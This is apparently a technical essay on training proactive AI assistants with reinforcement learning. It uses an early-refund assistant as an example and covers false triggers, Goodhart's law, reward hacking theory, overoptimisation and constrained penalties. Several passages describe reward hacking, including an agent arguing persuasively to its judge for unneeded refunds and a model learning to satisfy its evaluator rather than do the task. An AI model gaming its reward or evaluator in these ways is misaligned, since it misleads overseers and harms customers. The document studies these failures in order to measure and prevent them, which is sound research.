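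The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when the hit rate and the false alarm rate both rise. One solution is to compare the models at equal recall. In the first table, the assistant with better discrimination has 16.8 hits and 12.7 false alarms. The original assistant could also get 16.8 hits by lowering its threshold to 0.5, but it would then raise 24.7 false alarms. At equal recall, the new assistant raises about half as many false alarms, although it raises more than twice as many as the original did at its original threshold.

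Zhang and colleagues' search agents can be compared in the same way, but at nearly equal numbers of wrong answers instead of equal recall. Per 100 questions, the agent trained with a fixed reward for declining got about 49 right and 27 wrong. The agent whose reward for declining depended on the question got about 53 right and 28 wrong. The second agent was therefore better at choosing which questions to answer, though the gap of about four correct answers is small enough that more training runs could change it.

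When the false alarm rates don't match, we can compare $d'$ instead. Nama and colleagues report both rates for their group-conversation assistants. Before reinforcement learning, the assistants spoke at 47.9% of the turns that called for it and interrupted at 4.4% of the others, assuming the false interruption rate is a share of those other turns. This gives a $d'$ of 1.65. Afterwards the rates were 78% to 81% and 20% to 23%, which give a $d'$ between about 1.5 and 1.75. The assistants' ability to distinguish the two kinds of turn therefore hardly changed, while their threshold for speaking fell from about 1.7 to about 0.8, as one would expect from a reward designed to make them speak more readily.

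This calculation assumes that the two distributions have the same spread. Suppose that, in the first table, the spread of the evidence was 1.5 times as large when a refund was due as when it wasn't. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 would then reduce the calculated $d'$ from 1.5 to 1.33, although the assistant's discrimination hadn't changed. A small difference in $d'$ between two single points is therefore weak evidence that discrimination changed.

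A better test is to vary the agent's confidence threshold before and after training and plot hit rate against false-alarm rate for each. If the trained agent's normal behaviour lies on the untrained agent's curve, training only moved the threshold. A higher curve after training means discrimination improved, and a lower one means it got worse. If the curves cross, the answer depends on how many false alarms the developers will accept.

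The sweep needs a confidence score that varies from case to case, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Damani and colleagues' model trained only for correctness seems to have reported almost complete certainty every time, so a sweep of its stated confidence would show very little. Developers could instead sample the agent twenty times at each turn and use the share of samples that start a refund as its confidence.

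He and colleagues came closest to sweeping the threshold, using a model that followed the confidence threshold in its prompt. Their results show how far a threshold can move with the weights fixed. Measuring how training changed discrimination would require the same curve for the model before training.

The third test is to plot hits against false alarms at every checkpoint. If the points follow the untrained agent's curve, the threshold is moving. If they follow it for a while and then drop below it, the agent's discrimination started to decline there, and an earlier checkpoint with a lower threshold would probably be the better product. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not show where the decline began.

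Yin and colleagues' benchmark can't support any of these tests by itself, because it contains only impossible requests and so measures false alarms but not hits. The model did get better at tasks that require tools, so a much lower threshold for calling them may explain part of the result, but solving a task takes more than deciding to call a tool.

Ding and colleagues' published results aren't enough to run these tests either, though their data might be. They report no recall, since PT divides by the number of actions the agent predicted, not the number that were due. They could calculate recall from the reference labels by checking, for each action, whether the agent marked it ready before its period ended. On ABCD+ they could also use the actions that human agents took, which would avoid the phantom labels. They prompt the agent for a low, medium or high "trigger confidence" with each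 action, but never vary a threshold on it in the paper. Their training software calculates a false trigger rate after every rollout, but the paper's training curves show only the timing score, AC, Max AC, reward, loss and entropy.

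## Is this Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is an obvious name for what happened in these experiments, but people use it for two different claims. One is that optimising a proxy makes it a worse guide to the goal. If a retailer pays its staff for each call they mark as resolved, the mark soon stops showing that anyone solved the customer's problem. The other claim is that optimising one thing makes another worse. A courier firm that pays for speed gets faster deliveries and more broken parcels, but its record of delivery times is as accurate as before.

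The retailer needs a better measure of resolved calls, but the courier firm already measures speed well and needs to decide how many broken parcels it will accept in exchange for faster delivery.

Ding and colleagues describe ProActor's result as a trade-off, which they formalise as one between timing and matching the reference actions (AC). They treat the extra false triggers as a bounded downside of acting on more opportunities. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, attribute reward hacking in general to Goodhart's law. They say strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training, and that superficial features decide how those outputs score. Each description could be right about different experiments.

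### Four ways a proxy can stop working

According to Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. The paper distinguishes four kinds, which lead to different predictions about an assistant rewarded for early refunds.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose an LLM judge's score is a rollout's real quality plus a random error with the same variance. If a rollout scores two points above average, its real quality is on average only one point above average, because high scores partly reflect lucky errors. Developers could detect this by having a second judge with unrelated errors score the same rollouts, which would show a smaller improvement. Regressional Goodhart can't explain a rise in false triggers, because it shrinks gains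 without turning them into losses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind to deal with, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation moves a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal went together. An assistant that rarely acts may act early only in clear cases, so its early refunds are usually correct. After training on the timing rubric, the Home Loan agent marked 47% of its predictions ready, up from about 8%, and many of the added ones may have been unclear cases. Evidence of extremal Goodhart would be a bend, where accuracy holds steady as the agent becomes more active and then drops sharply. Home Loan may show this bend at the last step of the judge's weight, where FTR rose much faster for each point of PT, but the evidence for that jump is weak (see Section 2).

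In causal Goodhart, training raises the proxy without affecting what linked it to the goal. Good human agents may start refunds early because they understand the customer's problem, and that understanding also makes their refunds correct. Rewarding early refunds alone can produce them without the understanding. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. To test for this, developers could make an untrained assistant act two turns sooner and see whether customers benefit. ProActor's recorded conversations can't show whether they would, because the customers never reacted to the agent.

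Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with aims of its own. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. ProActor's judge reads the agent's explanation of each decision as well as the action, so an agent could in principle earn a higher score by arguing persuasively for an unneeded refund. Developers could check for this by hiding the explanations from the judge. If the scores of false triggers dropped much more than those of correct ones, the explanations had been inflating the scores of mistakes. The similar results with three judge models don't rule this out, since the same argument might earn a higher score from all three.

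### Paying for one of two tasks

The courier firm's problem fits a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employee divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers, for example, can spend time on test skills or on curiosity, but schools can score only the test skills. A bonus for test results may draw effort away from curiosity, even if the tests measure test skills perfectly.

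A simplified version of their result leaves out risk. Let $B_1$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. Suppose that for each extra unit of effort on the measured task, the employee puts $k$ units less into the other. The best bonus is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2.$$

If both kinds of effort are worth 10 and $k$ is 0.5, the employer should pay a bonus of 5. If $k$ is 1, the best bonus is zero, so a fixed wage is better than paying for results. If the tasks help each other, $k$ is negative and the bonus should exceed 10. Holmström and Milgrom's full formula also accounts for noisy measurement, which makes bonuses risky for the employee.

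A language model doesn't get tired, so it has no effort to divide, but a threshold for acting can have the same effect. When training lowers the threshold, the assistant starts more refunds that are due and also more that aren't. The group-conversation assistants in Section 7 changed in much the same way. This can happen even if the measure stays as accurate as before and the agent doesn't exploit it.

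### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a stronger result about attributes that the reward ignores. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The proxy reward covers only some of the attributes. If the agent raises the proxy reward to its optimum, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

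The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has reached the proxy's optimum while an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The agent could then give up a little of that attribute to gain more of a rewarded one, which would raise the proxy. So the agent had not reached the optimum.

For example, suppose the refund assistant's promptness $x$ and care $y$ share a budget, $x^2 + y^2 = 100$. The retailer values $x + y$, but the reward depends only on promptness.

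| Promptness | Care | Value to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The value rises at first because the assistant starts with too little promptness, and then it falls below its starting point. The reward measures promptness perfectly at every step, and promptness and care trade off smoothly, but a graph of these numbers would still look like a textbook case of Goodhart's law. A proxy that keeps rising while the goal falls therefore does not by itself show that the proxy has stopped working as a measure.

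A second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Roughly, gains in other attributes must not be able to make up for an unlimited fall in any one attribute, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A false trigger rate can't exceed 100%, so the refund assistant's losses are limited unless individual mistakes are extremely harmful.

Both theorems describe the end of optimisation, but agents in training often have room to improve several things at once. In the programming experiment from Section 6, for example, a model's programs crashed less often after training, even though the training didn't reward running without errors.

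### Which proxies could training exploit?

A reward can also include everything that matters and still get the weights wrong. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

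Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average rewards that a policy earns under the proxy and under the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it gives no reward for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

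That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but some policies, such as language models, can give each action any probability. For these policies, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are constant rewards and proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action, so in all other cases some change in those frequencies will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward.

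Suppose the true value of the refund assistant's work is 1 point for each well-timed action minus 2 for each false trigger, but the reward subtracts only 0.2 for each false trigger. A change that adds one well-timed action and one false trigger raises the reward by 0.8 and lowers the true value by 1. With a penalty of 1.9, far fewer harmful changes would raise the reward, but the proxy would still count as hackable because some would.

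This standard is too strict to pick out dangerous rewards, since almost every practical reward fails it. Failing it also doesn't show that training will find a harmful change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the untrained model. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, which is whether optimising the proxy would make the agent worse.

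By the break-even calculation in Section 3, training on the timing rubric made the ABCD+ agent worse if one false trigger does more harm than about 1.3 well-timed actions do good. But Laidlaw's definition applies to the policy that maximises the proxy, which a few days of training are unlikely to have produced.

Small errors in a reward can have large effects when an agent plans ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate step or go on to a goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying there.

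Early action is also a means to an end, because customers want their problem solved. An assistant rewarded at every turn for having a refund ready might earn the most reward by never completing the refund. ProActor's training probably didn't teach this behavior, because it scored each turn separately and the agent's actions couldn't affect later turns.

### When does more optimisation start to do harm?

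Suppose a judge scores 1,000 rollouts of three kinds:

| Rollouts | Number | Real quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 10 | −1 | 3 |

The average quality of the rollouts is 0.08. Keeping only the 100 highest-scoring rollouts raises it to 0.80, but keeping only the top 10 lowers it to −1. The judge scores 99% of the rollouts correctly, and its scores are useful until selection is so strong that the few rollouts it badly overrates make up most of those kept.

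*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this with a simple model, $M = G + \xi$, in which the measure $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$. The result depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how common very large values are. If the errors are normally distributed, the effect is weak. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure, as they are among the top 100 rollouts in the table.

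*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises this and later work as three regimes. When the goal has a heavier tail than the error, more optimisation keeps helping. As the error's tail gets heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal at the top approaches zero, and the authors describe further optimisation as useless. When the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative and optimisation does harm. The proofs cover only certain families of distributions.

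When both quality and the error in the score are normally distributed, a higher score still means higher expected quality, however high the score, so "useless" is too strong. The correlation between score and quality approaches zero among the top scores only because those scores become nearly identical while their quality still varies.

Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the proxy leaves so many qualities unconstrained. They also argue, more convincingly, that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Not knowing how heavy the error's tail is gives developers a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

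In ProActor, the judge's score can't exceed 1, so it has no heavy tail, but the harm from a mistake can be very large. If the judge gives 0.9 to a rollout that submits a loan application by mistake, the error in the score is about as large as the harm. Such errors depend on the goal, whereas the simplest models assume the two are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption.

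### Overoptimisation curves, then and now

Researchers measured a turning point before they had these theorems. In the 2022 experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a large reward model stood in for human judgment, which made the "true" score easy to measure. Smaller reward models trained on its labels served as proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell.

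The curves use a distance $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The true reward peaked at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and would return to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula was instead $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depended on the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed higher peaks.

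Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly, rather than declining smoothly, while the proxy kept rising. In one set of those experiments, reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

More recent results suggest that the fall depends on how much information the model and the reward have. In the story experiment from Section 5, accuracy fell slightly while the reward rose, but accuracy improved much more once Chandna and colleagues restored the missing text and used a newer model that reasoned first. The 2022 curves therefore don't imply that more optimisation will eventually make the model worse in every current training run.

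Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to expect performance to peak and then fall as an agent's capability increases. They study fixed rewards that depend only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts without any information, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable results. The theory assumes that the agent can find extreme strategies, which a refund assistant with a short list of permitted actions probably can't. Marklund and colleagues also note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

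*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial Goodhart because the models in its experiments weren't capable enough for it, and warned that its curves might not hold for models that were. Wang and colleagues argue that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and to satisfy the evaluator when that is easier than doing the task.

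An assistant that had learned this might act early only because it expected the judge to favour early action, and might stop if it expected the judge to favour caution. Ding and colleagues do not report testing whether their agent learned anything like this.

### Which explanation fits which experiment?

Omission from the reward best explains the results on impossible tool requests and unanswerable questions. Neither Yin and colleagues' training nor Shi and colleagues' main run rewarded models for declining. After training, the models' rate of declining had fallen close to its minimum in most of their tests, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem would predict.

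However, the theorem's mechanism doesn't quite apply. In the theorem, the agent gives up an omitted attribute to gain more of a rewarded one. These training sets contained no impossible requests, so a model could have kept declining them without losing any reward. The omission explains why training didn't protect the habit of declining, but not why the habit almost disappeared. That requires the further assumption that the models got into the habit of always answering the training questions and carried it over to impossible requests.

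Omission explains ProActor less well, because the timing rubric and the fixed-weight and three-phase rewards all explicitly penalised false triggers. A better explanation for the timing rubric is that the judge couldn't reliably recognise false triggers. With the fixed weights, the penalty was more likely too small to matter.

The Home Loan results closely fit a trade-off. Ding and colleagues trained agents there with 18 different rewards, and the agents rank in almost the same order by PT as by FTR, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In the runs that mixed the judge with Max AC at a fixed weight, PT was slightly lower at a weight of 0.5 than at 0.3, but FTR was lower too, so the two measures moved together even when they didn't follow the judge's weight. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an agent that marks more actions ready has more chances to raise both.

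The ABCD+ results fit a trade-off less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across eight rewards. Some agents there were worse than others on both measures, which a trade-off can't explain. For example, the fixed-weight reward gave a PT of 0.192 and an FTR of 0.050 when it used plain AC, but 0.147 and 0.070 when it used Max AC.

The task itself does not impose the trade-off seen on Home Loan. Gemini reached almost the same PT as the agent trained on the timing rubric, with hardly any false triggers. The trade-off therefore seems specific to the trained agent's model and training method.

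The same Home Loan runs can look like a harmless trade-off or like overoptimisation, depending on how much harm a false trigger does. The table applies the net value formula from Section 3 to the series that mixes the judge with AC. Harm is measured in well-timed actions, and the values are per 1,000 predictions, assuming PT and FTR have the same denominator.

| Judge's weight | Net value, harm of 0.5 | Net value, harm of 2 | Net value, harm of 4 |
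|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 44 | 28 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 31 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 63 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 14 | −57 |

If a false trigger does little harm, more weight on the judge is always better. With a harm of 2, the value peaks at a weight of 0.75 and then falls, much like an overoptimisation curve. With a harm of 4, the agent does best with no weight on the judge. The agents and their PT scores are the same in all three columns, so the shape of the curve can't show whether PT has become a worse measure of timing.

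Wen and colleagues' experiment is the clearest case of Goodhart's law in the strict sense. Evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers after training, so approval became weaker evidence that an answer was correct. The faults in the experiment's code limit how far this result applies to other training runs, but approval still became a less reliable measure in this one. The GPT-4o update may be a similar case, though there is less evidence for it.

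ProActor might also be partly a case of Goodhart's law in this sense. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple reward gives the same score to behaviours that differ in important ways. PT gives the same score to actions that come at the right moment and actions that come far too early. If most of the actions that training added were far too early, PT rose without a matching improvement in timing. The published results don't show how early the triggers were.

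### Does the label matter?

One objection to using the name so widely is that it then explains nothing. Training a model for one purpose usually makes something else worse. If every such case counts as Goodhart's law, we can't tell from the name whether the assistant fooled its judge, lowered its threshold or never had a reason to hold back.

The same objection applies to regressional Goodhart. If a basketball coach picks players by height, height is still an imperfect guide to ability, but no worse than before, because taller players are still better on average. Manheim and Garrabrant include this case because selecting on an imperfect measure always selects partly for error. But it fits poorly with their own definition, which requires the relationship between the measure and the goal to collapse.

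The best reply is that a trade-off nobody chose is still a failure of specification. A reward for speed alone doesn't penalize false triggers, even if the developers believe they are harmful. Under ProActor's fixed weights, a false trigger loses as much reward as a fifth of a unit of timing. Ding and colleagues chose the weights of the three-phase reward empirically, and they don't report an estimate of the harm that a false trigger does to a customer. They defended the trade-off after seeing the results rather than choosing it beforehand.

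This reply is right that the developers are responsible, but that doesn't make Goodhart's law a good explanation. An employer who pays only for speed has also specified the job badly, even if every delivery time is recorded accurately. Most of ProActor's results are more accurately described as a trade-off with the wrong weights, and this can be tested. If PT still measures timing, changing the weights should be enough to reduce false triggers, with some loss of speed. If it no longer does, changing the weights won't fix the problem, and the developers need a different measure.

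A trade-off at one level of optimisation could still turn into a collapse at a higher level. The ProActor runs lasted only two epochs, so they can't rule this out. Longer runs could rule it out if people labelled the earliest turn at which each action was appropriate and the developers compared PT with those labels at every checkpoint.

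## What keeps reliability from worsening?

The most direct way to prevent extra false triggers is to penalise them more heavily, but the smallest penalty that works changes as the policy changes (see Section 6). Developers may find it easier to decide how many false triggers they can accept and let the training program adjust the penalty to stay within that limit.

### Capping the side measure

As in Section 6, $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of well-timed actions and false triggers in a rollout. Let $d$ be the most false triggers per rollout that the developers will accept on average. They want the policy $\pi$ that solves

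$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[F] \le d.$$

Each rollout earns $T - \lambda F$, and after each batch the program changes the penalty weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{F} - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar{F}$ is the average number of false triggers per rollout in the latest batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of each change to the weight. The weight rises when $\bar{F}$ is above the cap and falls when it is below.

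Suppose the retailer accepts 0.05 false refunds per rollout, the weight starts at 1, and $\eta$ is 10. If a batch averages 0.12, the new weight is 1 + 10 × 0.07 = 1.7. If the next batch averages 0.03, the weight drops to 1.7 − 10 × 0.02 = 1.5. The penalty in Section 2's three-phase reward also rose during training, but on a fixed schedule, regardless of how many false triggers the agent made.

This formula caps the number of false refunds, not their share of all refunds. To cap the share at 5%, developers can replace $F$ with $F - 0.05N$, where $N$ is the number of refunds started, and set $d$ to zero. The agent could then meet the cap by adding easy, correct refunds while making as many mistakes as before.

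Dai and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which maximises helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness below a threshold. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation as the standard one. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) put thresholds on the separate parts of a combined reward model to limit overoptimisation.

When the reward and penalties in GRPO are added before being normalised (see Section 6), raising one penalty's weight also changes the effective weights of the reward and the other penalties. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by normalising each part separately, as GDPO does.

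The method was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from camera images. The main reward covered progress and comfort, and three rules covered collisions, driving in the wrong direction and leaving the drivable area. All the reinforcement learning runs in the table used separate normalisation. The best possible score is 1.

| Training | Progress | Avoids collisions | Stays on drivable area |
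|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.836 | 0.953 | 0.789 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.954 | 0.908 | 0.661 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 0.890 | 0.932 | 0.765 |
| Caps on rule-breaking | 0.796 | 0.957 | 0.928 |

When progress and the three rules were weighted equally, the rules had three quarters of the total weight, yet the car made more progress and broke each rule more often. The hand-tuned reward put 80% of its weight on staying in the drivable area, but compliance with that rule still got slightly worse. In the simple model of Section 6, a weight that large would have prevented this. Something else must have mattered too, perhaps that the test scenes were harder than the training scenes. The caps improved compliance with every rule but reduced progress somewhat.

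The caps allowed each kind of violation in up to 1% of training attempts, but the car left the drivable area in about 7% of the test scenes. Meeting a cap in training doesn't guarantee meeting it in new situations.

In a second experiment, Girgis and colleagues rewarded models for short answers to school maths problems and made correctness a constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly, compared with 76.8% under GDPO, but its answers averaged 257 tokens instead of 127. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 62.9% to 71.2% without longer answers, so the constraint didn't always worsen the rewarded measure.

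### What do penalties cost, and when do caps fail?

A fixed penalty can reduce unwanted actions by making the agent nearly useless. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service agents that have to keep unnecessary tool calls and requests for a human colleague under set caps. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO under a mild and a strict fixed penalty. They also left the agent's weights unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its instructions, with penalties that adjusted to each cap. The table gives the share of tasks completed, then the tool calls in excess of a reference solution.

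| Domain and cap on excess calls | Original agent | Mild penalty | Strict penalty | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 200% | 15%, 233% | 15%, 144% | 0%, 95% | 25%, 92% |
| Retail, 60% | 45%, 88% | 30%, 55% | 12.5%, 13% | 37.5%, 59% |
| Telecom, 40% | 25%, 124% | 17.5%, 32% | 2.5%, −17% | 30%, 38% |

Both penalties met every cap, but under the strict one the agent completed almost no airline or telecom tasks. Rewriting the instructions also met the caps and kept the agent more useful. The percentages move in steps of 5 or 2.5 points, which suggests only 20 or 40 test tasks per domain, so small differences mean little.

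The team also tested a version that uses an ordinary language model as the rewriter. With GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 as the agents, this version met every cap in all six combinations of agent and domain. According to the paper's text, accuracy stayed at or above its starting level in all six, but the results table shows a fall from 55% to 45% for GPT-5.1 on airline tasks. Dong and colleagues note that their method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

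A penalty for extra tool calls can also improve an agent's work if it still allows legitimate ones. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes agents rewarded for covering every tool call in a reference solution, which encourages them to try more calls. The penalty starts only when an agent makes over 50% more calls than the reference, so if the reference uses four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. Removing this penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. However, Chen and colleagues warn that a strong penalty early in training can teach the agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

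Some developers multiply the parts of the reward instead of subtracting a penalty. *CARE-PO* (2026) multiplies a score for using few tool calls by task success, so a failed attempt never scores above a successful one, however many calls it saves. But multiplication can remove useful feedback. When Girgis and colleagues trained the driving model with a reward that fell to zero after any broken rule, its collision score worsened from 0.953 to 0.897. An attempt that broke one rule earned the same as one that broke three, so training couldn't favour the safer attempt.

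Adjustable penalties also have problems. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that the penalty weights often swing up and down, which makes learning unstable. In simulated control tasks, *SB-TRPO* (2025) found that a PPO version of the method often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. For a clinical agent, *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) limits the weight on missed emergencies to 6 because it would otherwise grow large enough to destabilise training. Once a weight reaches such a limit, however, nothing forces the agent back under the cap on violations.

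The cap also depends on accurate counts. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the measured costs, the airline and telecom agents exceeded at least one cap. A consistent error is worse than noise because more data doesn't average it out. If a judge catches only half of the false triggers and makes no other mistakes, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%. If the judge also flags 10% of the correct refunds, an agent that starts a refund in every rollout can't get its measured rate below 10%. The penalty would keep rising until the agent started far fewer refunds, both correct and incorrect.

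A single cap for all actions lets the agent concentrate its mistakes where they do the most harm. The refund assistant could start many unwanted refunds and still meet a 5% cap if it never opened the wrong account. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives each spending limit its own penalty weight and corrects for how often each limit appears in training. A retailer could likewise set a separate cap for each kind of action, so that a rare but expensive mistake isn't hidden in the average.

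### A separate decision to act

Training with penalties fixes in the model's weights how much worse one outcome is than another. If wrong refunds become harder to reverse, developers generally have to retrain the model or switch to another one, as He and colleagues point out. Stating the new penalty in the prompt often isn't enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models hardly responded to penalties in the prompt, and that separate models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did better than a single model trained to adapt.

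Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead have the model estimate two probabilities and leave the decision to a formula. The model estimates the chance that a person needs help, $p_{\text{need}}$, and the chance that the person would accept the offer, $p_{\text{accept}}$. The agent intervenes only if

$$p_{\text{accept}} \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\, C_{FN}},$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missed help. The rule compares two expected costs. Offering help costs $(1 - p_{\text{accept}})\,C_{FA}$ on average, and staying silent costs $p_{\text{accept}}\, p_{\text{need}}\, C_{FN}$. The agent chooses the cheaper option.

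The table gives the lowest chance of acceptance at which the agent intervenes.

| Chance that help is needed | Missed help costs 4 times as much as a false alarm | A false alarm costs 1.2 times as much as missed help |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% | 80% |

An offer with a 50% chance of acceptance goes ahead in both rows of the first cost column and in neither row of the second. The developers can adjust the costs without changing the model's weights.

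Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that needing help and accepting it are independent. In practice, people who accept help usually need it. If everyone who would accept help also needs it, the formula counts the doubt about need twice, and the agent offers help too rarely.

Fu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 233 events that Lu and colleagues had collected. Recall rose from 73.8% for the plain model to 98.9% for the trained one, and the false alarm rate (again 100% minus precision) fell from 26.7% to 22.9%. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each offer was welcome. In a separate check on 229 events, their majority vote agreed with human volunteers 89% of the time.

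The result is weaker evidence for the decision rule than it seems. The trained model's published recall, precision and accuracy exactly match 178 welcome offers, 53 unwelcome ones, two misses and no correct silences, which means it offered help at 231 of the 233 events. The plain model's figures are slightly inconsistent, but they imply about 38 unwelcome offers and 54 correct silences. Training therefore increased the number of unwelcome offers, even though they made up a smaller share of all offers. Since the trained model almost never stayed quiet, most of the improvement must have come from making offers that the judges liked.

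Changing how heavily each type of error counted did affect the agent in a separate set of runs. When missed help counted four times as much as a false alarm, recall was 100% and the false alarm rate was 29.6%. When a false alarm counted 1.2 times as much as missed help, recall fell to 89.6% and the false alarm rate to 23.2%. An appendix inverts the formula for the threshold used in the code, which would make the agent offer help more readily as false alarms counted more. The agent did the opposite in these runs, so they probably used the correct formula.

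The ablations, which remove or replace one part at a time, show how much the rule depends on good estimates. With the plain model's own estimates, the formula gave 72% recall and 32% false alarms. A fixed threshold of 50% did better, with 92% recall and 28% false alarms. In the trained model, ignoring the estimate of need raised false alarms to a reported 62.5%, and ignoring the estimate of acceptance raised them to 29.1%. Adjusting both estimates to match observed outcomes lowered false alarms from 25.2% to 22.9%.

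In another ablation, the agent did a slower round of reasoning only when its estimate was close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. False alarms fell from 28.9% to 21.2%, and the slowest responses took about 20 milliseconds longer. When the agent did the slow round in every case, the false alarm rate was 24.8%. Careful reasoning therefore seems to help most with borderline decisions, though the difference is only about eight events.

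Fu and colleagues trained the model by distillation, using 1,800 selected examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The results therefore show that recall and the false alarm rate can improve together, but not that reinforcement learning can achieve this. The team came closest to testing reinforcement learning when it continued training with examples weighted by a reward-like score. Both measures then worsened, with false alarms rising to 29.3% and recall falling to 93.7%. The model was still imitating fixed examples, so reinforcement learning on its own rollouts might do better or worse.

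### Penalising a habit instead of every request

Agents that ask the user for help face a version of the same problem, because each request may improve the result but takes up the user's time. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, tested a training method called BAO on three puzzles. In each, an agent has up to 15 turns to discover something hidden, such as a mathematical rule or the twist in a story. At each turn the agent can investigate on its own or submit an answer for a simulated user to check.

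They first tried a plain penalty on contact with the user:

$$R - wU$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $U$ is the number of turns that involve the user, and $w$ is the penalty weight. The agents asked less often but solved fewer puzzles at all three weights the team tried.

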